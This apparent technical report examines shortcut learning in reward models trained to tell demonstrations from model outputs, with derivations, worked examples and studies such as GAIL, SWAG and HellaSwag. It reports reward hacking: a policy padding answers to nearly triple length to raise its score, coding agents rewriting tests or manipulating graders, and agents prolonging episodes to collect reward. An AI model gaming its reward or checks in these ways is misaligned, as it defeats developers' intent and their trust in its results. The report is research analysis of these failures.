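# Shortcut Learning in Reward Models Trained to Tell Demonstrations from Model Outputs

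## Demonstrations, reward models and shortcuts

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to an answer. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. Another method, which needs no comparisons, is to collect expert answers, have the language model being trained answer the same questions, and fit a classifier to tell the two sets apart. An answer then scores well if it looks like it came from the expert set.

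If the expert answers happen to be longer, length alone will sort many of the texts correctly. The classifier will then put weight on length, and a model trained to raise the score will start to pad its answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) reports a case where the initial gap in length was small. The expert answers came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not from people, and averaged 532 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers were training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model whose answers initially averaged about 574 tokens. They fitted the classifier once, left it unchanged and trained the model against its score. By the end, the model's answers averaged 1,480 tokens, nearly three times the expert average.

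### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over what to do next. After the words "the colour of the sky is", a language model gives "blue" a high probability and most other words a tiny one. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A robot's policy works the same way, with movements in place of tokens.

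A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour. A person can write or perform it, but in language model research the demonstrator is often a stronger model. For instance, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) collected the demonstrations for *Inverse-RLignment* from GPT-4. Results obtained this way may not carry over to human writing, because the habits that separate one model's prose from another's may differ from those that separate a model's prose from a person's.

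The most direct use of demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training raises the probability of each demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{demonstrations}} \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the demonstrated response and π the policy. Roboticists call this procedure behaviour cloning. Its familiar weakness is that the policy is trained to continue the demonstrator's partial responses but must later continue its own. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, restate a classical result. If the policy errs at rate ε in situations taken from the demonstrations, the best general guarantee allows mistakes over T steps to grow as T²ε, because one error leads to situations that no demonstration covers. Training in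 the situations the policy itself reaches reduces the growth to Tε. This guarantee assumes an expert who can give the right action in each new situation. A learned reward model does not supply that action, but it can score what the policy writes.

Reinforcement learning puts those scores to use. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high scorers more probable. Since the reward model has only seen certain kinds of text, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point:

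$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed reference, typically the model before this stage of training. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and β sets how heavily any difference is penalized. The penalty applies whether or not the change is an improvement. Wiliński and colleagues trained with β at 0.01, and the answers still grew longer.

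Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the same reward model, and it doesn't change the policy. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

The usual measure of how well these two-way classifiers separate demonstrations from policy outputs is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the classifier scores a random demonstration above a random policy output. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the policy's outputs tend to score as more expert-like than the expert's.

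A high AUC does not show that a classifier can judge quality. In a separate experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted classifiers to tell GPT-5.1 demonstrations from the outputs of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. On prompts outside the training set, the AUC was 0.833 for the classifier fitted to answers meant for adults and 0.910 for the one fitted to answers meant for children. The researchers then used the scores for best-of-16 selection and asked a third model to compare each top-scoring answer with another chosen at random from the same batch. Excluding ties, the top-scoring answer won 58.2% of the time, which is better than chance but modest next to the AUCs. The researchers think low variety among the 16 candidates is a plausible reason. A more basic reason, which they also point out, is that the classifiers had learned to separate two sources, while selection required them to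 rank answers from one.

### Preference labels and source labels

The standard reward model learns from preference labels. A judge sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A common way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that the judge prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting r means finding scores under which the judge's actual choices were likely. Both responses normally come from the same model, so marks of authorship are of little help in predicting the choice.

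A source label records only where a response came from. Demonstrations get a 1 and policy outputs get a 0 regardless of quality, so a demonstration with a factual error still gets a 1. A classifier trained to predict this label is a source classifier, usually called a discriminator in work on adversarial training, where the classifier and the policy learn against each other. Ideally, its score reflects the density ratio, which is how much more probable a response is under the demonstrations than under the policy. The method relies on the demonstrations being better on the whole and on the classifier learning the differences that make them better.

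Sun and van der Schaar warned in their 2024 paper that a reward model trained to tell demonstrations from model outputs may pick up shortcuts. Demonstrations usually come from a different writer than the model under training, and that writer's preference for certain verbs or a certain layout can dominate what the reward model learns. Wiliński and colleagues ran a control in which GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, once with the expert instructions used for demonstrations and once with a neutral prompt. AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 when the second set came from GPT-OSS-20B. The drop suggests that a good part of what made the original sets easy to separate was not the expert instructions. Some of it may reflect differences in quality between the two models, so the control does not isolate style.

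Preference labels are also flawed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey, reports that human raters tend to give longer answers higher marks, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness, and that reward models learn this bias. Length affects preference labels through raters' judgement of quality, even if that judgement is poor, whereas it can correlate with source labels merely because demonstrations and model outputs happen to differ in length.

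The obvious reason to use source labels is cost. Preference annotation is noisy, and the best results need fresh comparisons throughout training, which is expensive. Some data also cannot leave the organisation that holds it, so outside annotators cannot label it. Many organisations already have demonstrations, though. Sun and van der Schaar give the examples of diagnoses attached to patient records and conversations between skilled support agents and customers.

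The saving depends on the demonstrations already existing. The same two researchers concede in their 2025 survey that asking people to write ideal responses at scale is prohibitively expensive, and that most people are better at choosing between answers than writing them. If experimenters buy demonstrations from a stronger model instead, they pay for API access rather than annotators.

The other attraction of a source classifier is that it gives the developer a reward function, which SFT does not. That function could score new answers, select among samples in best-of-N, or explain why one response ranks above another, and the policy can keep training against it on its own responses. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes a method that learns a reward model and a policy together from demonstrations alone, and reports better benchmark results than SFT. With 500 GPT-5.1 demonstrations,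 Wiliński and colleagues found that SFT beat the original model in 57.9% of the comparisons that a judge model could decide, and that further training on a source-trained reward raised this to 65.5%. The gain looks real but small, though the 95% intervals just touch and both figures rely on one judge model, which may favor certain styles.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a range of failures under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that appeared on the scans. Pneumonia was more common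 at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could guess fairly well from the hospital alone, having learned little about the disease.

Testing on a random held-out part of the data, as is usual, would have missed this because held-out scans from the same hospitals carry the same tokens. Only data that differ systematically from the training data can separate the shortcut from the rule the developer wanted. The same holds for a source classifier. If the demonstrations are longer than the policy's outputs, the held-out demonstrations will be longer too, so a high AUC on held-out data cannot rule out that the classifier is mostly measuring length.

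Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two conditions that work together. First, the data must contain a regularity that can serve as a shortcut, such as grass appearing in nearly all photographs of cows. Larger datasets do not remove such regularities. Second, the training method must allow the model to rely on the shortcut. A classifier learns whatever is sufficient to separate its classes on the data at hand. It does not have to learn what a typical member of either class is like, so it can ignore most of the features that define a cow.

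Their definition needs a small adjustment here. In the hospital case, the label correctly recorded who had pneumonia, but the classifier used the wrong features to predict it. With a source label, length may be a valid feature. If GPT-5.1 does write longer answers, a classifier can use length to identify the source and do its assigned task without error. The problem is that the developer wanted the label to stand for quality. A shortcut in a source-trained reward is therefore a feature that predicts the label but is not what the developer meant the label to stand for.

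### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what can happen next. They distinguish the true reward, which is what the designer cares about, from a proxy, which is what training can measure. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other. In symbols, with J for the average total reward a policy earns, some π and π′ satisfy

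$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it assigns 1 to cleaning the attic alone and 0 to cleaning the other two rooms, while the true values are 1 and 2. This proxy is hackable because it ranks the worse choice above the better one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but omits the kitchen is not hackable, since it never ranks a worse choice of rooms strictly above a better one.

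Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that pick actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant and so useless for training. They conclude that rewards learned from data, including those inferred from demonstrations, are better treated as aids to training than as goals to maximise. They also admit that the definition is strict, since a single pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if no training run would reach them. Almost every useful reward model is hackable in this sense, whichever label it learned from. The practical risk depends on whether optimisation finds the policies where the proxy and the true reward diverge, and on how much damage that does.

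In everyday usage, "reward hacking" has a looser meaning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the term for any effective but unintended way to obtain reward, whether the reward signal is flawed or the environment has a bug that lets the system skip the task. Wang and colleagues sort today's cases into four levels. The lowest is exploiting surface features such as length, flattery and formatting. The second is inventing reasoning that a grader cannot tell from real reasoning, the third is manipulating the grader, and the highest is tampering with the environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it has to pass. Padding an answer to raise its score from a source classifier belongs to the lowest level.

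Reward hacking can occur without a shortcut in a learned reward, as in the case of the agent that rewrites its tests. A shortcut is a fault in what the reward model learned, and it exists whether or not anyone trains on the score, so it is not in itself reward hacking. The fault may do little harm while the classifier only sorts existing texts, because length correlates with the source in those texts. But a policy trained on the score can write longer answers without any of the qualities that accompanied length in the demonstrations, and every extra paragraph raises its score. In the run with GPT-5.1 demonstrations, the last measured AUC on held-out prompts was 0.076, meaning that the unchanged classifier rated the policy's answer as more expert-like than the expert's in about 92 of every 100 random pairings.

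## How a classifier of sources becomes a reward

A source classifier reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that y is a demonstration. Write p for the probability of a response under the demonstrations and q for its probability under the policy, both for a given prompt. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log D(x,y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log(1 - D(x,y))]$$

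The first term grows when the classifier gives a demonstration a low D, and the second grows when it gives a policy output a high D.

### The optimal classifier

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out which classifier minimises this loss. Their own interest was in generating images, with one network producing pictures while a second learned to tell them from real ones. The argument applies equally to text. A single response adds −[p log D + q log(1 − D)] to the loss, and a classifier with no limits on its form can set D for that response without disturbing any other. The derivative is zero where p/D = q/(1 − D), which gives

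$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

If the demonstrator writes a response three times as often as the policy does, Bayes' rule gives a D\* of 0.75 for an equal mixture of the two sources, because three of every four copies of that response are demonstrations. An unequal mixture multiplies each response's odds of being a demonstration by the same factor, so the ranking of responses doesn't change.

A neural classifier normally computes an unbounded number first, called the logit, and then applies the logistic function to it. Undoing that last step for the optimal classifier gives

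$$\ell = \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \log\frac{p}{q}$$

This is the logarithm of the density ratio. It is zero for a response both sources write equally often, +0.69 for one the demonstrator writes twice as often, and −0.69 for one the policy writes twice as often.

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function. Neither assumption holds in practice, but the derivation is still useful because more data or a larger network cannot remove a fault that remains in D\*.

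### Rewarding the policy with the logit

Suppose the policy receives the logit as its reward. Its average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

so a higher average reward means a smaller divergence from the demonstrations. Researchers call this one the reverse KL divergence, since the average runs over the policy's responses and not the demonstrator's. Sun and van der Schaar derived the reward for language models this way in their 2024 paper. They could not compute the divergence directly, since nobody knows the probability that a human expert or a closed model would give to a particular answer. The classifier gets round this by estimating the ratio from samples alone.

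The same paper shows that SFT minimises the forward divergence, KL(p‖q). *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains that the forward divergence penalises a model heavily for leaving out things that appear in the data and very little for producing things that never would. The reverse divergence does the opposite. A policy trained on the logit can therefore ignore part of the demonstrator's range with little penalty, provided that what it does write could pass for a demonstration.

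There is a catch in the formula above. The classifier learned from the policy as it was at one moment, which we can call q₀. Once training has moved the policy to some new q, its average reward under the old classifier is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p}{q_0}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

The extra term is a bonus for moving away from q₀. The bonus and its slope are both zero at the start, so the first small step reduces the reverse KL. Arjovsky and Bottou also use this identity. In later steps, part of the reward comes only from differing from the old policy. A KL penalty of weight 1 towards q₀ would cancel the bonus exactly. With no penalty and no refitting, the best policy writes only the response with the highest density ratio, even if the demonstrator almost never wrote it.

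### Training on pairs

Some developers train on pairs instead of labeling each response separately. They pair a demonstration with a policy output for the same prompt, mark the demonstration as preferred, and train with the Bradley–Terry loss. This has the same optimum as the source classifier, although it looks like ordinary preference learning.

*RLVF* (2024), a paper on training language models from written feedback, gives the proof. Take two responses y and y′, one from each source, with the order hidden. The probability that y is the demonstration is

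$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{p(y)\,q(y')}{p(y)\,q(y') + p(y')\,q(y)}$$

Bradley–Terry sets this equal to σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Taking the log-odds of both sides leaves

$$r(y) - r(y') = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - \log\frac{p(y')}{q(y')}$$

and so the optimal score is log(p/q) + C(x), where C(x) can be any number that depends on the prompt alone. The constant drops out because the loss only ever compares responses to the same prompt. It makes no difference to best-of-N, which also stays within one prompt, though it does mean that a score of zero no longer marks a response that both sources write equally often.

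*RLVF* checks the result on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. It draws the preferred actions from one distribution and the rejected actions from a shifted copy, then fits a score to 100 million pairs. The fitted score matches the formula. Each action appears two million times on average, so the test confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about a network that has to learn from a few hundred long answers.

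The choice of loss therefore does not protect against shortcuts. Unlike in ordinary preference data, the label in these pairs identifies only which response is the demonstration, and calling that response "preferred" adds no information about why anyone should prefer it.

### Four forms of the reward

The logit is one of several rewards that researchers compute from the same classifier. Each of the following rewards increases with the logit, but at a different rate.

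| Reward | In terms of the logit ℓ | Range | Slope as ℓ rises | Where it goes flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | below 0, no lower limit | 1 − D | on responses that look like demonstrations |
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + e^ℓ) | above 0, no upper limit | D | on responses that look like policy outputs |
| logit | ℓ | no limits | 1 | nowhere |
| D | 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | 0 to 1 | D(1 − D) | at both ends |

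All four rewards rank responses in the same order, so best-of-N selects the same response whichever reward the developer uses. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. In a flat region, two responses get nearly the same reward, so the update barely favours one over the other.

Early in training, Goodfellow and colleagues' generator produced images so poor that the classifier confidently rejected them. The original objective, equivalent to −log(1 − D), was flat there, so they switched to log D, which is steep in that region but flat where the classifier confidently accepts the images. The switch also changes what is minimised. Arjovsky and Bottou show that a step on log D reduces the reverse KL minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. Because that second term is subtracted, part of the step pushes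 the distributions apart.

The reward −log(1 − D) has no upper bound, so developers cap it in practice to keep training stable, as *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes. D needs no cap, but Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that it did worst of three bounded, S-shaped rewards in a simplified version of Space Invaders, which they attribute to its gentle slope. The comparison covered only that game and used demonstrations from a trained agent.

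The sign of the reward causes a subtler problem when the policy receives a reward at every step. −log(1 − D) is always positive, so an agent can gain by prolonging the episode, even if it does nothing useful. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that kept collecting this reward without attempting the task. log D is always negative, which gives an agent a reason to end the episode early. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated control tasks to compare such design choices. In tasks where a fall or a dropped pen ends the episode, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the other rewards. Its advantage disappeared when they added an artificial end state that removed the incentive to last longer, which means that much of the apparent imitation had come from the reward's sign.

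Language models usually get one reward for a finished response, so a positive reward does not by itself encourage longer answers. Giving a reward of −log(1 − D), which is always positive, for every token would encourage longer answers even if the classifier had learned nothing about length.

No form of the reward works best in every case. With the end state included, Orsini and colleagues got the best results from the logit when the demonstrations came from trained agents, and from −log(1 − D) when they came from people. They conclude that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones.

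### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built the reward into a complete training method, usually shortened to GAIL. Their policies controlled simulated bodies, so the classifier scored a situation together with the action taken in it. In this setting p and q describe how often the demonstrator and the policy reach each such combination. Training repeats three steps:

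1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program records what it does.
2. The classifier takes a gradient step towards separating these recordings from the demonstrations.
3. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step with the classifier's output as its reward. The step is deliberately small, so that a noisy estimate cannot throw the policy far off course.

In this report's notation, the reward is −log(1 − D). Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that the data came from the policy, so in their paper log D is a cost.

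The second step changes the reward in every round. If training succeeds completely, the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations, and the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 for everything. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that the final classifier then rewards all behaviour equally. This happens because the GAIL reward describes only how the demonstrations differ from the current policy, whereas a reward model fitted to human preferences is supposed to describe good answers in general.

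Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, using demonstrations from policies they had trained on each task's true cost. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance at almost every dataset size. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving an arm to a target. GAIL used about as much simulator time as training the demonstrators had taken.

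These are good results, and the true cost confirms them independently of the classifier. But the setting was favourable. The demonstrator and imitator had the same body in the same simulator, so they probably differed in few ways unrelated to the task, whereas two writers can differ in hundreds.

### A worked example

In a simple example, each question has right and wrong answers. The demonstrations are right 80% of the time and use curly quotation marks 95% of the time. The policy is right 60% of the time and uses curly marks 5% of the time, with straight ones otherwise. If being right and using curly marks are independent within each source, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add, so each feature contributes separately to the logit.

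A right answer contributes ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 and a wrong one ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69, so correcting a wrong answer adds 0.98. Curly marks contribute ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and straight ones −2.94, so switching from straight to curly marks adds 5.89, six times as much as correcting the answer.

| Answer | Share of demonstrations | Share of policy outputs | Logit | log D | −log(1 − D) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
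| right, curly | 76% | 3% | 3.23 | −0.04 | 3.27 | 0.96 |
| wrong, curly | 19% | 2% | 2.25 | −0.10 | 2.35 | 0.90 |
| right, straight | 4% | 57% | −2.66 | −2.72 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| wrong, straight | 1% | 38% | −3.64 | −3.66 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A wrong answer with curly quotation marks scores 2.25, while a right answer with straight ones scores −2.66. The classifier is D\*, computed from the exact probabilities, so no other classifier would have a lower loss. The reward is high for curly marks because they separate the sources well, and how well a feature does that need not depend on how much anyone cares about it.

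For a yes-or-no feature, the value is the log-odds of the feature in the demonstrations minus its log-odds in the policy's outputs. The demonstrator in this example would have to be right 99.8% of the time before correctness outweighed punctuation. The formula gives a value of zero to anything that both sources do equally often. If the demonstrator and policy both avoid dangerous advice in 99% of their answers, the classifier does not reward the policy for avoiding it unless someone refits the classifier after the policy has changed.

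AUC would not reveal the problem. The optimal classifier has an AUC of 0.96 here, while one that used only quotation marks would reach 0.95 and one that used only correctness would reach 0.60. A developer who saw the AUC fall from 0.96 to 0.95 would hardly suspect that the classifier had stopped using correctness.

The harm depends on how the developer uses the score. The top score still goes to a right answer with curly marks, so strong enough selection finds answers that have both. With best-of-16 on this policy, the selected answer is wrong but has curly marks about 17% of the time, even though the 16 samples almost always include a right one. It is right the other 83% of the time, well above the policy's usual 60%, so the score still carries information about correctness.

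Reinforcement learning can change the policy itself, and here punctuation offers a larger and probably easier gain than correctness. Using curly marks in every answer would raise the average logit by 5.59, compared with 0.39 for getting every answer right. Once all the answers have curly marks, a correct answer still scores 0.98 higher than an incorrect one under the logit, but only 0.06 higher under log D or D, because both are nearly flat there. If the classifier stays unchanged, the shortcut can therefore remove most of the reward for correctness.

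The density ratio is the right quantity for making one distribution match another. If the goal is to match the demonstrations, a policy that did so completely would be right 80% of the time and use a lot of curly quotation marks, which is harmless. Problems arise when a developer treats the ratio as a measure of quality, by ranking answers with it or training a policy to maximize it.

### When the two sources barely overlap

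In the example, every kind of answer occurs in both sources, so the density ratio is finite and the data determine it. Arjovsky and Bottou study what happens without that overlap. An image generator that turns a short list of random numbers into a large picture can produce only a thin slice of all possible pictures, and real photographs probably occupy a thin slice too. Two such slices almost never coincide. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect classifier then exists and is constant around almost every image from either source. The KL divergence between the sources is infinite in both directions, however close the slices are.

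In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the data), then trained a new classifier to tell its output from real images. The classifier's error quickly fell towards zero in each case, even after 25 epochs, when the generated images looked remarkably good. It sometimes reached perfect accuracy in under 50 training steps. This suggests that a classifier can separate two sources almost perfectly even when they differ little in quality.

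The theorems do not carry over directly to text. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so its outputs and the demonstrations overlap in principle. In a finite dataset they may not overlap at all, because two long answers are almost never identical. A flexible enough classifier can then separate the training examples perfectly in many different ways.

Suppose that every demonstration has curly quotation marks and opens with a one-sentence summary, and that no policy output has either. A classifier could use only the marks, only the opening, or some mixture of the two, and it would fit the data perfectly in each case. But these classifiers may score an answer with curly marks and no summary differently, and no example in either set shows which score is right. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point in passing when they noted in their proof that the discriminator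 D does not need to be defined for anything that neither source produces. A policy in training can easily start to produce such answers, and the classifier will still score them.

The data no longer determine the value of correctness, which they fixed at 0.98 in the first example. Once the marks alone predict every label, also checking the facts barely lowers the classifier's loss. The size of the scores becomes arbitrary too. Doubling all the logits of a perfect separator always lowers the cross-entropy, so the scores keep growing as long as training continues, and they no longer estimate a density ratio.

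Language-model experiments do not always reach this extreme. The classifiers that Wiliński and colleagues fitted to GPT-5.1 demonstrations did not perfectly separate demonstrations from model outputs on new prompts, so the two sources overlap somewhat in the features those classifiers used. A stronger classifier might find less overlap.

The common response is to keep the classifier from becoming too accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues updated theirs once per generator update, partly because training it to completion on a finite dataset would cause overfitting. Orsini and colleagues found that the best learning rate for the classifier could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding noise to the classifier's inputs so that the two distributions overlap, which is easy with pixels but much harder with words. These measures make the scores less extreme, but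 they don't supply the missing evidence about which feature should count, so the classifier's learning biases determine whether it relies on punctuation or correctness.

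## Why the classifier relies on surface differences

In the quotation-mark example, even the optimal classifier relied more on punctuation than on correctness. The training method adds further bias. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. When several features predict the label, a network trained this way tends to rely on the easiest one to learn, even if a harder one predicts the label just as well or better.

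### Simplicity bias

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Many saw it as a benefit, since simple rules often work well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

To measure simplicity precisely, one experiment used artificial data in which every feature is a number. For the simple feature, negative values belong to one class and positive values to the other, so a single cut separates them. For a complex feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four cuts. Each example had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly.

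The researchers then shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to break its connection to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once had almost no effect on the scores. The result was the same for three types of network, and one type still did not use the complex features when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the researchers removed the simple one.

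A version with images gave the same result. Each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit to classify the images, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In these tests, ignoring the complex features did not hurt accuracy. Shah and colleagues next added noise to the simple feature, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. An optimal classifier would have made no mistakes, so the five-point loss came from how the networks learned. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem.

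Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this kind of evidence comes from partly artificial datasets, because features are hard to define in natural data. These experiments also differ from reward modeling in that a reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so what is easy for it to learn depends on what it learned in pretraining. Length and layout are surely easy. Whether a medical answer is right is probably harder, but Shah and colleagues' experiments don't show how much harder.

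### Gradient starvation

One explanation for the bias is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) develops the theory for cross-entropy, the loss that source classifiers normally use.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of features, with weight w_k on feature f_k. For a demonstration the loss is −log D, and its gradient with respect to one weight is

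$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -(1-D)\,f_k$$

The factor 1 − D, the classifier's remaining error on that example, appears in the gradient for every weight. At the start of training, D and the factor are both about 0.5. If formatting is easy to learn and soon raises the logit to 5, D rises to 0.993 and the factor falls to 0.007. The gradient towards using correctness is then about 75 times smaller, although correctness predicts the label as well as before.

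Pezeshki and colleagues show the effect with points on a plane that form two crescents. When the crescents interlock, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser, other architectures and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

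They also prove a version of this for the fully trained network. If two features interact during training, making the stronger one stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes, two features and very wide networks whose output is almost linear in their weights.

Their test on photographs of celebrities is closer to practice. The network had to tell blond hair from dark hair, but few of the blond people in the training data were men, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the images. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men. The network had relied heavily on gender, even though hair colour was visible in every photograph and was what the label recorded.

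Another of their experiments is weaker evidence, though its result looks more dramatic. They trained a network to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and coloured each digit so that colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Accuracy fell from 91.1% in training to 23.7% in testing. However, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was the better predictor in training, so even an ideal classifier would have relied on it.

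To remedy this, the researchers penalise large logits, which prevents 1 − D from shrinking to almost nothing. The penalty raised accuracy to 83.2% on blond men and 68.4% on the test digits, though they had access to the test conditions when tuning it for the digits. The network still learned colour, but it also learned shape.

Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to a chess book that marks the best move in each game with a red arrow. A reader who learns to follow the arrows has no reason to learn chess. They think the problem is that learning stops there, not that the reader learns to follow the arrows. That view is reasonable for a classifier that only sorts existing examples. In a reward model, relying on surface differences does harm even if the model has also learned what makes a response good, because a policy trained on the score can raise it by copying the surface features of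 demonstrations.

### Surface traces in benchmark datasets

Several well-known datasets show how classifiers handle natural material from two sources. People wrote all the text in the Story Cloze test, in which a program reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between a right ending and a wrong one. The same crowd worker wrote both endings, so differences between authors could not reveal which ending was right.

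Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple linear classifier to pick the right ending to a story from the endings alone, using their length and short sequences of words and characters. It was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best published system scored only 2.3 points higher. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates".

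Another of their comparisons is closer to the case of source labels. The dataset also includes complete stories whose authors wrote their own endings, which average 11 words. The right endings that other people added to unfinished stories average 8.75 words. Both kinds are good endings, but the classifier detected how an ending came to be written more easily than whether it made sense. It told the two kinds apart with 68.5% accuracy, but separated right endings from wrong ones with only 64.5% accuracy when it judged them one at a time.

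Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to remove such traces while building their dataset. SWAG has 113,000 questions, each with the start of a video caption and four possible endings. The correct ending is usually the one a person wrote, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The researchers chose the wrong endings by a procedure they call adversarial filtering:

1. A language model writes 1,023 endings for each caption, and the program starts with a small selection of them.
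2. The program splits the captions at random into a training part and a test part. It trains classifiers on the training part to recognise the human endings.
3. In the test part, it replaces the machine endings that these classifiers easily reject with others that they find more convincing.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with new splits until the classifiers do little better than chance.

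The classifiers could use only style, such as length, predictability and word choice, and their accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Even so, a stronger model given only the endings of the finished questions was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The best model given the whole question scored 59.2%, and people scored 88%.

Soon afterwards BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, scored 86.7%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on the full question with its words in order. So the bias towards surface features is not limited to small networks trained from scratch.

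Filtering had removed only the traces that its own classifiers could detect. When the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on the old generator's endings never fell below about 75%. On endings from GPT, a better generator, it fell below 30%. They built HellaSwag by using GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them. The best model scored 47.3% on it, and people scored 95.6%. Traces were harder to remove from longer texts. For how-to articles, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two-sentence endings and 50% on three-sentence endings. This matters for reward models because the answers they score often run to hundreds of words.

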